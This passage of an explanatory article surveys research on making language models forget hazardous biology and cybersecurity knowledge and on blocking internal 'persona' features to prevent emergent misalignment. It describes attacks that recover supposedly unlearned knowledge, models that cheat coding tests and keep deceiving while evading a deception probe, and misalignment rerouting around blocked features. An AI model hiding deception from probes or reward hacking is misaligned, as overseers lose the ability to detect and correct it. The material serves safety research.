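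$$\mathcal{L}_f=\|a'(x_f)-c\,u\|_2^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_r=\|a'(x_r)-a(x_r)\|_2^2.$$

Here $a$ is the original model's activation at one chosen layer, and $a'$ is the activation of the model in training. The developer picks the unit vector $u$ at random before training and keeps it fixed, and $c$ is a large constant. The loss penalises any change on harmless text and pulls every activation on hazardous text towards the same long, meaningless vector. Unlike the loss for circuit breakers, it sets a target for both direction and length.

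If training reduced the first loss to zero, all hazardous texts would produce the same activation at that layer, and no information about their content could pass beyond it. Real RMU models fall well short of this. In 2024, researchers compared Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot, with a version that had gone through RMU for hazardous biology and cybersecurity. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations were similar up to the targeted layer. After it they differed sharply, and the RMU model's were much larger. When the researchers asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to an antiviral drug, the original model named one, and the RMU model wrote "The" followed by blank lines. RMU seemed to work mainly by adding junk to the residual stream whenever the text looked hazardous.

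Junk of this kind is easy to remove. The researchers estimated its direction, $\hat u$, by subtracting the original model's average activation on hazardous prompts from the RMU model's, and then removed that direction while the model ran. Suppose that RMU does nothing except add $k\hat u$ to the original activation $a$. Removing the direction gives

$$(a+k\hat u)-\big((a+k\hat u)\cdot\hat u\big)\hat u=a-(a\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u.$$

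The junk is gone, however large $k$ was, and the only other loss is $a$'s own component along $\hat u$. Zephyr's residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, so for a random direction this component accounts for about 1/4,096 of the activation's squared length on average. If the junk were the only thing hiding the hazardous knowledge, removing it should have brought that knowledge back almost completely.

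The model produced coherent sentences again and regained about 71% of its lost performance on the biology questions, but only 45% on the cybersecurity questions. Its new answer to the influenza question was that no such mutation was known. Only a shallow part of RMU's effect therefore disappears with the junk, while a deeper part remains.

The researchers suspected that the deeper part comes from the weights that RMU edits. RMU changes what units in the MLPs write to the residual stream but not what they respond to. A unit that used to supply a fact about viruses may now write junk instead, and removing the junk won't restore the fact. The researchers' preliminary checks of this were inconclusive. Removing one direction is about the simplest attack available, and a stronger one might recover more, so the deeper part is only an upper limit on what RMU deleted.

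In a study listed by MATS, a research training programme, clamping SAE features had side effects similar to or larger than RMU's, so it is not obviously a more precise alternative.

### An oracle and two students

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what happens when a model's outputs almost perfectly match those of a model that never saw the forbidden material. (They are a different group from the Lee and colleagues who studied DPO.)

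They first trained an oracle, a model that had never seen the forbidden material. In one experiment, the forbidden ability was Korean. They trained a reference model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and an oracle of the same design on only the English. In the other experiment, the forbidden ability was multiplication and division. The reference model learned these along with addition, subtraction and ordinary English, while the oracle got extra English text in place of the multiplication and division.

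Lee and colleagues then trained two students to imitate the oracle. One started as a copy of the reference model, so at the outset it could handle Korean. The other started from random weights. For every text $x$, whether permitted or forbidden, training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the oracle's probabilities for the next token, $p_O$, and the student's, $p_S$:

$$\sum_y p_O(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_O(y\mid x)}{p_S(y\mid x)}.$$

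This is zero only if the two models give every possible token $y$ the same probability. It fell close to zero for both students. Neither student's outputs on these texts showed any more knowledge of Korean than the oracle's did.

The researchers then trained all three models on the forbidden material for 500 steps at each of several learning rates (sizes of training step). They judged each model by the run that brought back the most forbidden knowledge. The student that began as the reference model regained its Korean quickly. The student that began from random weights learned Korean slowly, at nearly the same speed as the oracle. The pattern was the same for multiplication and division, and at every learning rate.

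A model with just two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is $g\times k$, where $k$ represents the stored knowledge and $g$ determines how much of it reaches the output. An attacker trains the model to output 10 by minimising $\tfrac12(10-gk)^2$. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step adds $0.01\,(10-gk)\,k$ to $g$ and $0.01\,(10-gk)\,g$ to $k$.

Suppose the treated model has $g=0$ and $k=10$. Its output is 0, but one step raises $g$ to 1 and the output to 10. A model that never learned the material might have $g=0$ and $k=0.1$. Its output is also 0, but one step raises it only to 0.001, and it needs more than 40 steps to reach 5. No test of the models' outputs before the attack could tell them apart.

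Lee and colleagues matched the students to the oracle only on text like the training text, so some unusual prompt might have revealed that one of them still knew Korean. But an evaluator would have to find that prompt. The experiment therefore shows that a model may not be ignorant even if it responds to every question in a large test exactly as an ignorant model would.

### Copying the outputs into new weights

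The student that started from random weights also suggests a remedy. It learned only from the oracle's outputs, and it could not have learned Korean from those. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller models that cost less to run.

Lee and colleagues next replaced the oracle with models that had undergone ordinary unlearning. Besides RMU, they used Gradient Difference and MaxEnt. Gradient Difference trains a model to predict forbidden text badly and permitted text well. MaxEnt pushes the model's predictions on forbidden text towards equal probability for every token. These models all relearned the forbidden ability quickly. When the researchers distilled them into new models with random starting weights, the new models relearned it much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

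The result of distillation depends on the quality of the model that the student copies. In the arithmetic experiment, the model treated with RMU still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems, and its accuracy on the permitted ones had fallen to 62%. The model treated with MaxEnt solved 1.3% of the forbidden problems and 80% of the permitted ones. Distillation helped less after RMU than after MaxEnt.

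Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one partially. In their method UNDO, the weights $\theta$ of the unlearned model become

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its size. At $\alpha=0$ the model is unchanged, and at $\alpha=1$ none of the old weights remain. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one. More damage takes more computation to repair but leaves less of the old ability to recover. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires someone to label all of it.

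Distillation might also keep a harmful tendency out of the student model, provided that the tendency never shows in the outputs the student copies. This is speculative, and the condition is hard to guarantee. If the distillation texts included a cue like those in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the student would learn the misbehaviour too.

### Answers that the models still rank first

Relearning shows that an ability was easy to bring back, but not where the ability was in the meantime. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked for it in published models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They compared each MLP neuron with the same neuron before unlearning, and checked whether the models still favoured the right answers.

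A news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures. The test has 1,987 four-option questions. When the models had to answer with a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

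A model that had never read about cybersecurity might also recognise some of those right answers from their wording, and only a comparison with such a model would show how many. The evidence from inside the models is harder to explain this way. In several models, the researchers returned only a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again.

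Shone and Dunlap found two main ways in which unlearning had hidden the answers. In some models, it had created something like a backdoor triggered by text about cybersecurity. Such text disrupts the model's internal computation, much as RMU's junk does. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test hid the answers this way.

In other models, the middle layers seemed to compute the answer and the last layers suppressed it. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forbidden text badly, had this effect, as did NPO, SimNPO and TAR. All four methods strengthened neurons that are active on every kind of text, by a factor of 3 to 50 in most cases and by hundreds under TAR. The late layers replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the reverse of the late correction in Deng's Qwen model.

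Nine of the 23 models did not rank most of the right answers first, so some of them may have lost the knowledge. But failing to rank the right answers first is weak evidence of deletion. Models treated with two further methods, K-FADE and CUT, ranked only 32% to 47% of the right answers first. Unlearning had shifted their activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction, and removing that direction raised the figure to between 72% and 84%. The study's conclusion that most of the methods it tested appear to hide knowledge is therefore well supported for this benchmark, and the number of real deletions could be smaller than nine.

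### One fact, many neurons

A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), gives one reason why deletion is difficult. Models spread each fact over many neurons, and each neuron helps with many facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron contributes the word "John" to the names of both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who switched off this neuron to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking would also damage its knowledge of the Bible.

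For 15 of the 18 facts in the study, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the fact, 凤凰网 reports. When they changed the neurons used to recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. It had lost the specific fact but kept enough related knowledge to give a plausible wrong answer.

Related knowledge can also restore a deleted fact. If a model has unlearned that Anna is Ben's grandmother but retains the facts that Anna is Clara's mother and Clara is Ben's mother, it can infer the deleted fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes this as a common weakness of methods that target facts one at a time. It proposes mapping the chains of reasoning that lead back to a fact as a network. An algorithm then finds a minimum cut, the smallest set of links whose removal breaks every chain, and the developer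 unlearns those links as well. This makes the fact harder to recover, but the links are also knowledge, and some may be useful. For example, a developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of an explosive has to decide how much ordinary chemistry to remove with it.

An attacker may be able to recover supposedly forgotten knowledge through prompts alone, without seeing a model's activations or retraining it. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes an experiment in which standard tests suggested that forgetting had succeeded, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested that it hadn't. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't tell us how a typical method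 performs, but it does show that hidden knowledge can matter even when a company keeps its weights secret.

### Keeping knowledge out from the start

The simplest way to avoid having to delete knowledge is never to let the model learn it. In 2025, Anthropic experimented with removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its models' pre-training data. A model trained on filtered data has no suppressed knowledge of the material for an attacker to recover. The oracles in Lee and colleagues' experiments were filtered models, and their slow relearning is the best evidence that filtering acts on the cause of this kind of misuse.

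An attacker can still teach the material to a filtered model, given enough text and computation, or paste a document on explosives into the prompt. Filtering forces the attacker to supply the missing material, so the protection it gives depends on how hard that material is to obtain.

Pre-training datasets are so large that Lee and colleagues consider precise filtering impractical, and the model trains on any dangerous text that the filter misses. A filtered model also has one fixed set of abilities, so a company that wants to offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else has to pre-train two models.

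Acting early could also help with harmful tendencies, but the developer would have to change different texts. Anthropic's *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models trained on documents that discuss reward hacking, without demonstrating it, became more likely to engage in it. Removing virology from the data would not remove these documents.

Developers can add training texts as well as remove them. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Anthropic first taught models the content of the document that describes how they should behave, then trained them to behave that way. It found that the later training generalised better. The argument for this order is that training builds on whatever is already in the weights. A model that already knows the intended principles may interpret examples of good conduct as instances of them, whereas one that learns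 them last may only add them to older habits. But Baines and colleagues' experiment with the charter showed that principles taught early don't always last.

### Modules that a developer can remove

*Gradient Routing*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains why developers might want to control where a model stores what it learns. Penalising a model for showing an ability can train it to keep the ability but not use it when the penalty applies. Gradient routing instead lets the ability develop in a chosen part of the model.

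Training adjusts each weight according to a number called its gradient. Gradient routing sets some gradients to zero, depending on the text, so that only selected weights learn from that text.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, build on this idea in a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). They add a group of extra units to every MLP layer for each dangerous subject. If $C$ is the set of general units and $M_j$ is the module for subject $j$, a layer's output is

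$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i\in C}m_i v_i+\sum_j s_j\sum_{i\in M_j}m_i v_i,$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. As before, $m_i$ is how strongly a unit responds and $v_i$ is what it writes to the residual stream.

When the model reads a text about virology during training, the general weights and the virology module both help to predict the next token. They don't learn from it equally. With $\eta$ as the learning rate and $L$ as the prediction loss, the rule is

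$$\theta_{\text{vir}}\leftarrow\theta_{\text{vir}}-\eta\,\nabla L,\qquad \theta_{\text{gen}}\leftarrow\theta_{\text{gen}}-\eta\,b\,\nabla L.$$

The switch $b$ is 0 on steps when training freezes the general weights and 1 otherwise. The more often $b$ is 0, the more of the virology knowledge ends up in the module. In the strictest version, $b$ is always 0 for dangerous subjects. On general text, the general weights learn as usual. Training also occasionally turns on a random module during these steps, so that the model works well with any combination of modules.

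To remove knowledge of virology, the developer deletes the virology module. Roland and colleagues used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run yields $2^4=16$ configurations. Filtering would need 16 runs to produce the same set.

They first tested GRAM on two million simple children's stories, with topics such as aliens standing in for dangerous subjects. Removing a topic's module from a small model left it almost as bad at predicting stories on that topic as a model never trained on any. They then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of the four dangerous subjects. Deleting modules was nearly as effective as filtering, and performance on general text stayed close to that of a model trained on everything.

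With both GRAM and filtering, the removal also held up well when the researchers trained the models on malicious data to bring the abilities back. But a model treated with MaxEnt after its original training recovered almost the full ability of one that had never unlearned anything. These results match those of the oracle experiment, but this test used realistic subjects instead of Korean and a model eight times as large.

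Roland and colleagues also compared GRAM with a modular approach that trains a model on filtered data, then adds each subject back as a separate small set of weights using a common technique called LoRA. This removed subjects about as well as GRAM did, but turning on several LoRA add-ons at once made the model worse at everything, while GRAM's modules worked well together.

GRAM also did better than filtering when half of the data had no labels. A filtered model treats unlabelled virology text as general text, so it learns the virology in its general weights. GRAM keeps all modules on for unlabelled text, and most of the learning happens in the relevant module, probably because the virology module already responds to such text. Deleting that module then also removes some of the knowledge learned from unlabelled text. However, the researchers removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier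 would tend to miss particular kinds of text. They list this as an open question.

### Does the removal hold in larger models?

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more data for larger models. They measured performance by how far through training an ordinary model of the same size reached the same prediction loss. A score of 0.5 means the modified model predicts as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

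On this measure, removal worked better in larger models. With the virology module off, they fell further behind their ordinary counterparts on virology, and they made up less of the difference after an attack. Filtering showed the same trend.

This measure is relative, though, and the larger models were still better at the removed subject than the smaller ones in absolute terms. The risk of misuse depends on what a model can do, and a model far behind a very capable virologist could still be dangerous. The experiments also measured how well the models predict text, which is only loosely related to how much they would help someone carry out a laboratory project.

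Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that GRAM has not been used in production training and that no Claude model uses it. Developers would also have to work out how to fine-tune a GRAM model into an assistant. If fine-tuning examples mention viruses while the module is off, the general weights could learn some of the knowledge that the routing had kept out of them.

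GRAM can delete knowledge from one copy of a model while leaving it in another. If a company publishes a model's weights without the virology module, people who download them get a model that lacks most of the virology knowledge. The company's own copy still contains the module, so anyone who steals that copy gets the knowledge too.

### Is cheap unlearning impossible?

The failures so far have led some researchers to suspect that nobody will find a robust way to remove an ability from a finished model with little compute. They argue that networks don't store abilities as separate parts. Training finds weights useful for prediction, and the same weights support many abilities. To remove an ability, a developer would have to rebuild the structure that supports it, and the compute needed grows with the amount of structure. A method that uses little compute changes the weights only slightly,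 so the structure survives and an attacker only has to reconnect it to the output.

The argument fits the oracle experiment and explains why UNDO became more robust as the damage increased. MaxEnt failed even in the 800-million-parameter experiment, where each dangerous subject made up only about 0.25% of the data. That result counts against the objection that explosives chemistry could be easier to remove than Korean because it is a tiny part of any real dataset, while Korean made up half of the reference model's training data.

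However, these experiments tested only particular methods, which may have failed partly because they edited too few parts of the model. Many methods for erasing a concept edit only the MLPs, although models also store knowledge in token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. Editing the embeddings as well makes erased concepts harder to relearn. RMU needs little compute, yet at least one simple attack doesn't repair the damage done by its deeper part. If facts can be read from individual neurons, as Shone and Dunlap argue, developers may also learn to target knowledge more precisely, at least for single facts.

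The cost also depends on what the developer already planned to do. UNDO costs 60% to 80% as much as retraining, which would be an enormous sum for a leading model. But a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one could unlearn first at little extra cost. GRAM is cheap compared with training many filtered models, but the developer has to choose the subjects before pre-training begins and can't apply it to an existing model. So far, methods that make small changes to a finished model have not removed broad abilities in a way that survives retraining, but the evidence does not show that such removal is impossible.

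### Knowledge that has no clear boundary

Even filtering and GRAM assume that someone can tell dangerous material from harmless material. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. A narrow filter for explosives, for example, would leave in the data most of the chemistry useful for making them, while a broad one would make the model bad at chemistry.

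The distinction between deleted and hidden knowledge is harder to draw for models that reason well. A model that has never seen a particular procedure may still derive it from general principles, much as a model can infer a deleted family relationship from related facts. Developers therefore have to remove more knowledge from a model that reasons better to prevent it from reconstructing the procedure. A model that can search the web or keep learning after release could also acquire the missing material that way.

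## Can blocking internal features during training prevent misalignment?

A harmful tendency is harder to keep out of a model than knowledge of virology, because the texts that cause the tendency may look unrelated to it, as insecure code does. But in emergent misalignment, researchers can see which internal features grow stronger as the tendency forms, and they can try to stop those features from growing during training.

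### Villains from pre-training

The features that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o suggest why training on bad advice about cars could lead a model to recommend robbing a bank. The toxic persona feature responds most to quotes from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, such as long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Wang and colleagues propose that pre-training teaches a model to write as many kinds of character, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens a bad character, because making that character more active makes bad advice more likely, and the character's other behaviour becomes more likely too. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some models they trained by reinforcement learning.

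Similar features exist in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four of them. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the other way returned them almost to normal.

Nadaf found such a structure without using a misaligned model. He had an ordinary Qwen model read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of them as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the descriptions. When he added the resulting directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned, while a random direction of the same size had no such effect.

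Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested whether the persona makes bad examples easier to fit. In Qwen2.5-32B, pushing the activations towards the persona lowered the training loss on insecure code. It also lowered the loss on secure code, by about 70% as much, so only part of the effect is specific to bad examples.

### Three ways to keep training from using a persona

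Preventative steering, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025, adds a vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. It uses persona vectors, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to character traits. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) removes chosen directions instead. BLOCK-EM changes the training loss rather than the activations, adding a penalty whenever selected features become stronger than they were in the original model. In all three cases, the developer releases the model without the intervention.

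A model with one adjustable number shows why these methods could prevent a trait. Let $p$ be how strongly the weights produce a bad persona, starting at 0, and let $r$ be the strength that reaches the later layers. Suppose that the bad examples are easiest to fit when $r$ is 3, so that training minimises

$$\tfrac12(3-r)^2.$$

Without any intervention, $r=p$ and training raises $p$ to 3. An operator who later subtracts 3 while the model runs only masks the trait, because $p$ is still 3.

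With preventative steering, the developer adds 3 during training, and the later layers receive $r=p+3$. This already fits the examples when $p=0$, so $p$ stays at 0 and the persona is absent once the steering stops.

Ablation fixes $r$ at 0 regardless of the weights. Changing $p$ then has no effect on the loss, so training leaves $p$ unchanged and has to fit the examples some other way. A penalty of $10p^2$ instead raises the loss when training uses the persona to fit the examples. Training settles at $p=3/21$, or about 0.14, where a small increase in $p$ would add as much to the penalty as it would take off the rest of the loss.

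| During training | Strength that reaches later layers | $p$ after training |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $p$ | 3 |
| Adding 3 (preventative steering) | $p+3$ | 0 |
| Subtracting 3 | $p-3$ | 6 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of $10p^2$ | $p$ | 0.14 |

The third row, in which the developer subtracts the persona during training, is the worst of the five, though it looks like the obvious defence. The weights have to produce twice as much of the persona to fit the examples, and all of it remains when the developer stops subtracting it.

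Drake and Eberstadt saw something like this in real models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful medical advice, and 24.2% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they steered the model away from the persona during training, the figure rose to 49.7%. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. Steering in random directions did not raise it in either model. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the steering by moving the model further towards the persona.

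### Training without the persona

CAFT has worked well against the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Casademunt and colleagues reduced it about tenfold in a Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a Mistral model. Drake and Eberstadt removed only one persona direction during fine-tuning. In one run, 2.0% of the model's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code almost as often (8.0% compared with 10.4%), so it had learned the narrow task with less of the broad misalignment.

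Nadaf found a larger effect. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of his model's answers were misaligned. When he removed the persona directions throughout fine-tuning, none of 2,100 answers were misaligned. Removing the same number of random directions instead left the rate at 27.5%.

He also removed the persona directions from an already misaligned model while it ran, which eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt did a similar experiment on their medical-advice model and eliminated about half. Perhaps once the persona is available, fine-tuning builds other routes to misaligned answers that later removal doesn't affect. Removal while the model runs may also be a weaker operation, and Nadaf's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the timing mattered a great deal. Three attempts to edit the tendency out of the weights after training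 also failed.

The block that completely prevented emergent misalignment also stopped Nadaf's model from giving the bad advice it was fine-tuned to give, with its score for that behaviour falling from 0.902 to zero. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that learned nothing from its bad examples would also show no emergent misalignment. The model could still learn a harmless task under the same block, so the block hadn't stopped learning in general. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice in one field may already be part of the persona, in which case no block could separate the two.

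### How BLOCK-EM selects and penalises features

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) pursue the harder goal of preventing broad misalignment while still letting the model learn to give bad advice in one field. Most of their experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer open model from Meta, and an SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 20.

The researchers first fine-tune a copy of the model on incorrect financial advice until it becomes broadly misaligned. They then run this copy and the original on 44 prompts and compare each feature's average strength. The 250 features that rose most and the 250 that fell most become candidates.

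Many of these features may have shifted without contributing to the misalignment, so each candidate has to pass an induce-and-repair test. Steering the original model with the feature should cause misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned model in the opposite direction should reduce them. The test leaves a shortlist of up to 80 features. For each of these, the researchers find the strongest steering that keeps incoherent answers at or below 10%, and compute

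$$\text{score}(k)=\big[m_{\text{orig}}(k)-m_{\text{orig}}\big]+\big[m_{\text{mis}}-m_{\text{mis}}(k)\big].$$

Here $m_{\text{orig}}$ and $m_{\text{mis}}$ are the rates of misaligned answers from the original model and its misaligned copy without steering, and $m_{\text{orig}}(k)$ and $m_{\text{mis}}(k)$ are the rates when the researchers steer with feature $k$. They keep 20 features and divide them into $K^+$, those that became stronger in the misaligned copy, and $K^-$, those that became weaker.

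The researchers then return to the original model and fine-tune it again on bad advice, with a frozen copy alongside for comparison. If $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ in the model in training and $z_k^0$ is its strength in the frozen copy on the same text, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\in K^+}\text{ReLU}(z_k-z_k^0)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\text{ReLU}(z_k^0-z_k)^2\right].$$

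The average covers the tokens of the training answers. Training minimises the usual fine-tuning loss plus $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is one-sided, so a feature in $K^+$ adds to it only when the feature is stronger than in the frozen copy. If a feature has strength 2 in the frozen copy and 5 in the model being trained, it adds $(5-2)^2=9$. If its strength falls to 1, it adds nothing, because a drop is a move away from misalignment. The penalty therefore leaves in place whatever use the model made of these features before fine-tuning, and training can change all other features freely.

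### Results after one pass through the data

After ordinary fine-tuning on the bad financial advice, 40% of the model's answers to 29 prompts that the researchers had not used to select features were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. With a moderate penalty ($\lambda=1{,}000$), the rate fell to 21%, and almost no answers were incoherent. A much stronger penalty ($\lambda=100{,}000$) reduced the rate to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent.

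Much of that incoherence seems avoidable. The penalty acts at layer 20, so only the ordinary fine-tuning loss trains the later layers. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed close to its level without the penalty.

The researchers also reused the 20 features from the financial model while fine-tuning on bad examples from six fields. At $\lambda=13{,}000$, misalignment fell by 93% on average. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models gave the intended bad advice about 4% less often than without the penalty. This suggests that bad advice in different fields produces misalignment partly through the same features. The researchers repeated the procedure on a smaller Llama model and a Qwen model, and again found large reductions in misalignment.

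Control experiments support the choice of features. Penalising 20 random features didn't reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 that had shifted most reduced it only partly. Randomly swapping features between $K^+$ and $K^-$ also weakened the effect, so the penalty does more than restrict the model's activity in general.

The number of blocked features also mattered. Misalignment dropped sharply once the researchers blocked about 13, but blocking only the last three features added, between 10 and 13, had little effect. Apparently no small group of features was responsible, and blocking worked only when it covered enough of them at once.

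Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their method, BLOCK-EM, with preventative steering, inoculation prompting, steering after training, and a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities. BLOCK-EM offered the best trade-off between preventing misalignment and learning the intended task. But these comparisons don't show how the models behave on prompts that resemble the bad training examples, where misalignment can persist after it has disappeared from answers to standard questions.

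### Misalignment returns with longer training

These results all come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes with the penalty still in place, misalignment gradually came back, even at high values of $\lambda$. In one model with $\lambda=3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so a rising penalty does not explain the misalignment.

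The researchers considered three explanations. The features might have changed meaning during training, so that the penalty no longer blocked what it was supposed to block. Layers after the block might have learned to produce misaligned answers from activations that looked harmless. Or layers up to the block might have learned to use directions outside the selected set that have the same effect as the blocked features.

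Ustaomeroglu and Qu have fairly weak evidence that the features kept their meaning. The SAE could still reconstruct the activations at layer 20 accurately after longer training, and earlier research found that SAE features often remain stable when developers turn a base model into a chatbot. But an SAE can reconstruct activations well even if some features now play a different role, and they describe the reconstruction test only as a lightweight check.

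Freezing layers 21 to 32 during the longer training tested the role of the later layers more directly. Misalignment still returned, so it can return without changes to these layers, though they may contribute when they are free to change.

The researchers then used activation patching, which replaces activations in one model with those another model computes for the same text. They patched activations from the original model into the model whose misalignment had returned. When they patched only the prompt's activations, patching an early layer reduced misalignment more than patching a late one. In another experiment, they patched the layer-20 activation for each new token as the model wrote its answer. No answers were misaligned or incoherent, and the model refused only 2% of the prompts. Since the later layers were unchanged, whatever caused the misalignment must already have been present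 in the activations at layer 20.

That experiment shows where the problem is but not which directions cause it, because it replaces the whole activation. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore repeated their search for features, comparing the model whose misalignment had returned with the original. They found 20 features at layer 20 that could still steer misalignment, though on average only about 60% as strongly as the first set. When they repeated the longer training while blocking a larger set that included newly found features, misalignment stayed consistently lower.

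They conclude that the model most likely rerouted through uncovered directions at or before layer 20. The freezing and patching experiments support this well. The enlarged set is weaker evidence than it seems, because it contained 100 features instead of 20. Larger sets also reduced misalignment more in the one-pass experiments, where it made little difference which model the features came from. Some of the improvement may therefore come from blocking more features, whether or not they belong to the new route.

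The near-zero penalty is also limited evidence because it covers only the answers in the training data. The blocked features could still become stronger on other prompts. The repeated search makes rerouting plausible, but it doesn't rule out such a change in the blocked features.

The model with one adjustable number can also show why a return might take time. Suppose that a second direction has strength $q$ and contributes a tenth as much per unit, so that the later layers receive $r=p+0.1q$. With a penalty on $p$ alone, the examples still fit with zero penalty at $p=0$ and $q=30$, but training is slow to reach that solution. A small change in $q$ improves the fit a tenth as much as the same change in $p$, so training moves $q$ a tenth as fast, and each unit of movement contributes a tenth as much. The second direction's contribution to $r$ therefore grows a hundred times more slowly than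 the first's would have without the penalty, and the block looks complete if training stops early.

The 20 features therefore contribute causally to misalignment, but the model can also become misaligned through other routes. Here that happened during ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Cui and colleagues had to search deliberately for a way around their clamp.

### Training against an internal signal

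BLOCK-EM's failure illustrates a more general hazard. An internal signal is useful because it tends to accompany some behaviour. If training penalises the signal, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the behaviour or by producing it without the signal. In the second case, the behaviour remains and the developer can no longer use the signal to detect it.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) tests this hazard in a realistic coding task, where models sometimes cheat by writing code that fits only the test cases. The researchers penalised a model whenever a probe detected deception in its activations. Some models remained honest, but others continued to deceive without setting off the probe, either because their activations had changed or because they wrote deceptive text that it didn't detect.

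The cause of the changed activations was unexpected. They drifted during reinforcement learning whether or not the researchers applied the penalty, and the penalty encouraged only the other kind of evasion, through the text. According to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, theory predicts this for policy gradient methods, the usual family of reinforcement learning algorithms. The mathematics also helps to explain how such training differs from BLOCK-EM. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes the text $y$, and let $R_\theta(y)$ be a reward that depends on the model's own activations. The average reward changes with the weights according to

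$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big].$$

The first term on the right makes highly rewarded texts more likely. The second changes the activations that the probe reads without changing the text. Policy gradient methods use only the first term, so they don't directly train the model to hide the signal. BLOCK-EM trains on fixed texts, and its penalty acts like the second term, adjusting the weights to change the activations on those texts. This makes it easier for training to weaken the signal without changing the underlying behaviour.

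*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that training reliably produces honest models when the penalty is large enough and the constraint keeping the model close to its starting point is strong enough. The constraint probably helps by discouraging elaborate ways around the probe.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, obtained another favourable result in *Features as Rewards*. They used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. One pair of probes finds claims that are probably false. The model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, then has to retract or correct them, and another pair of probes rewards it for doing this well. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new answer, so the trained model can't earn a better reward by changing its own activations.

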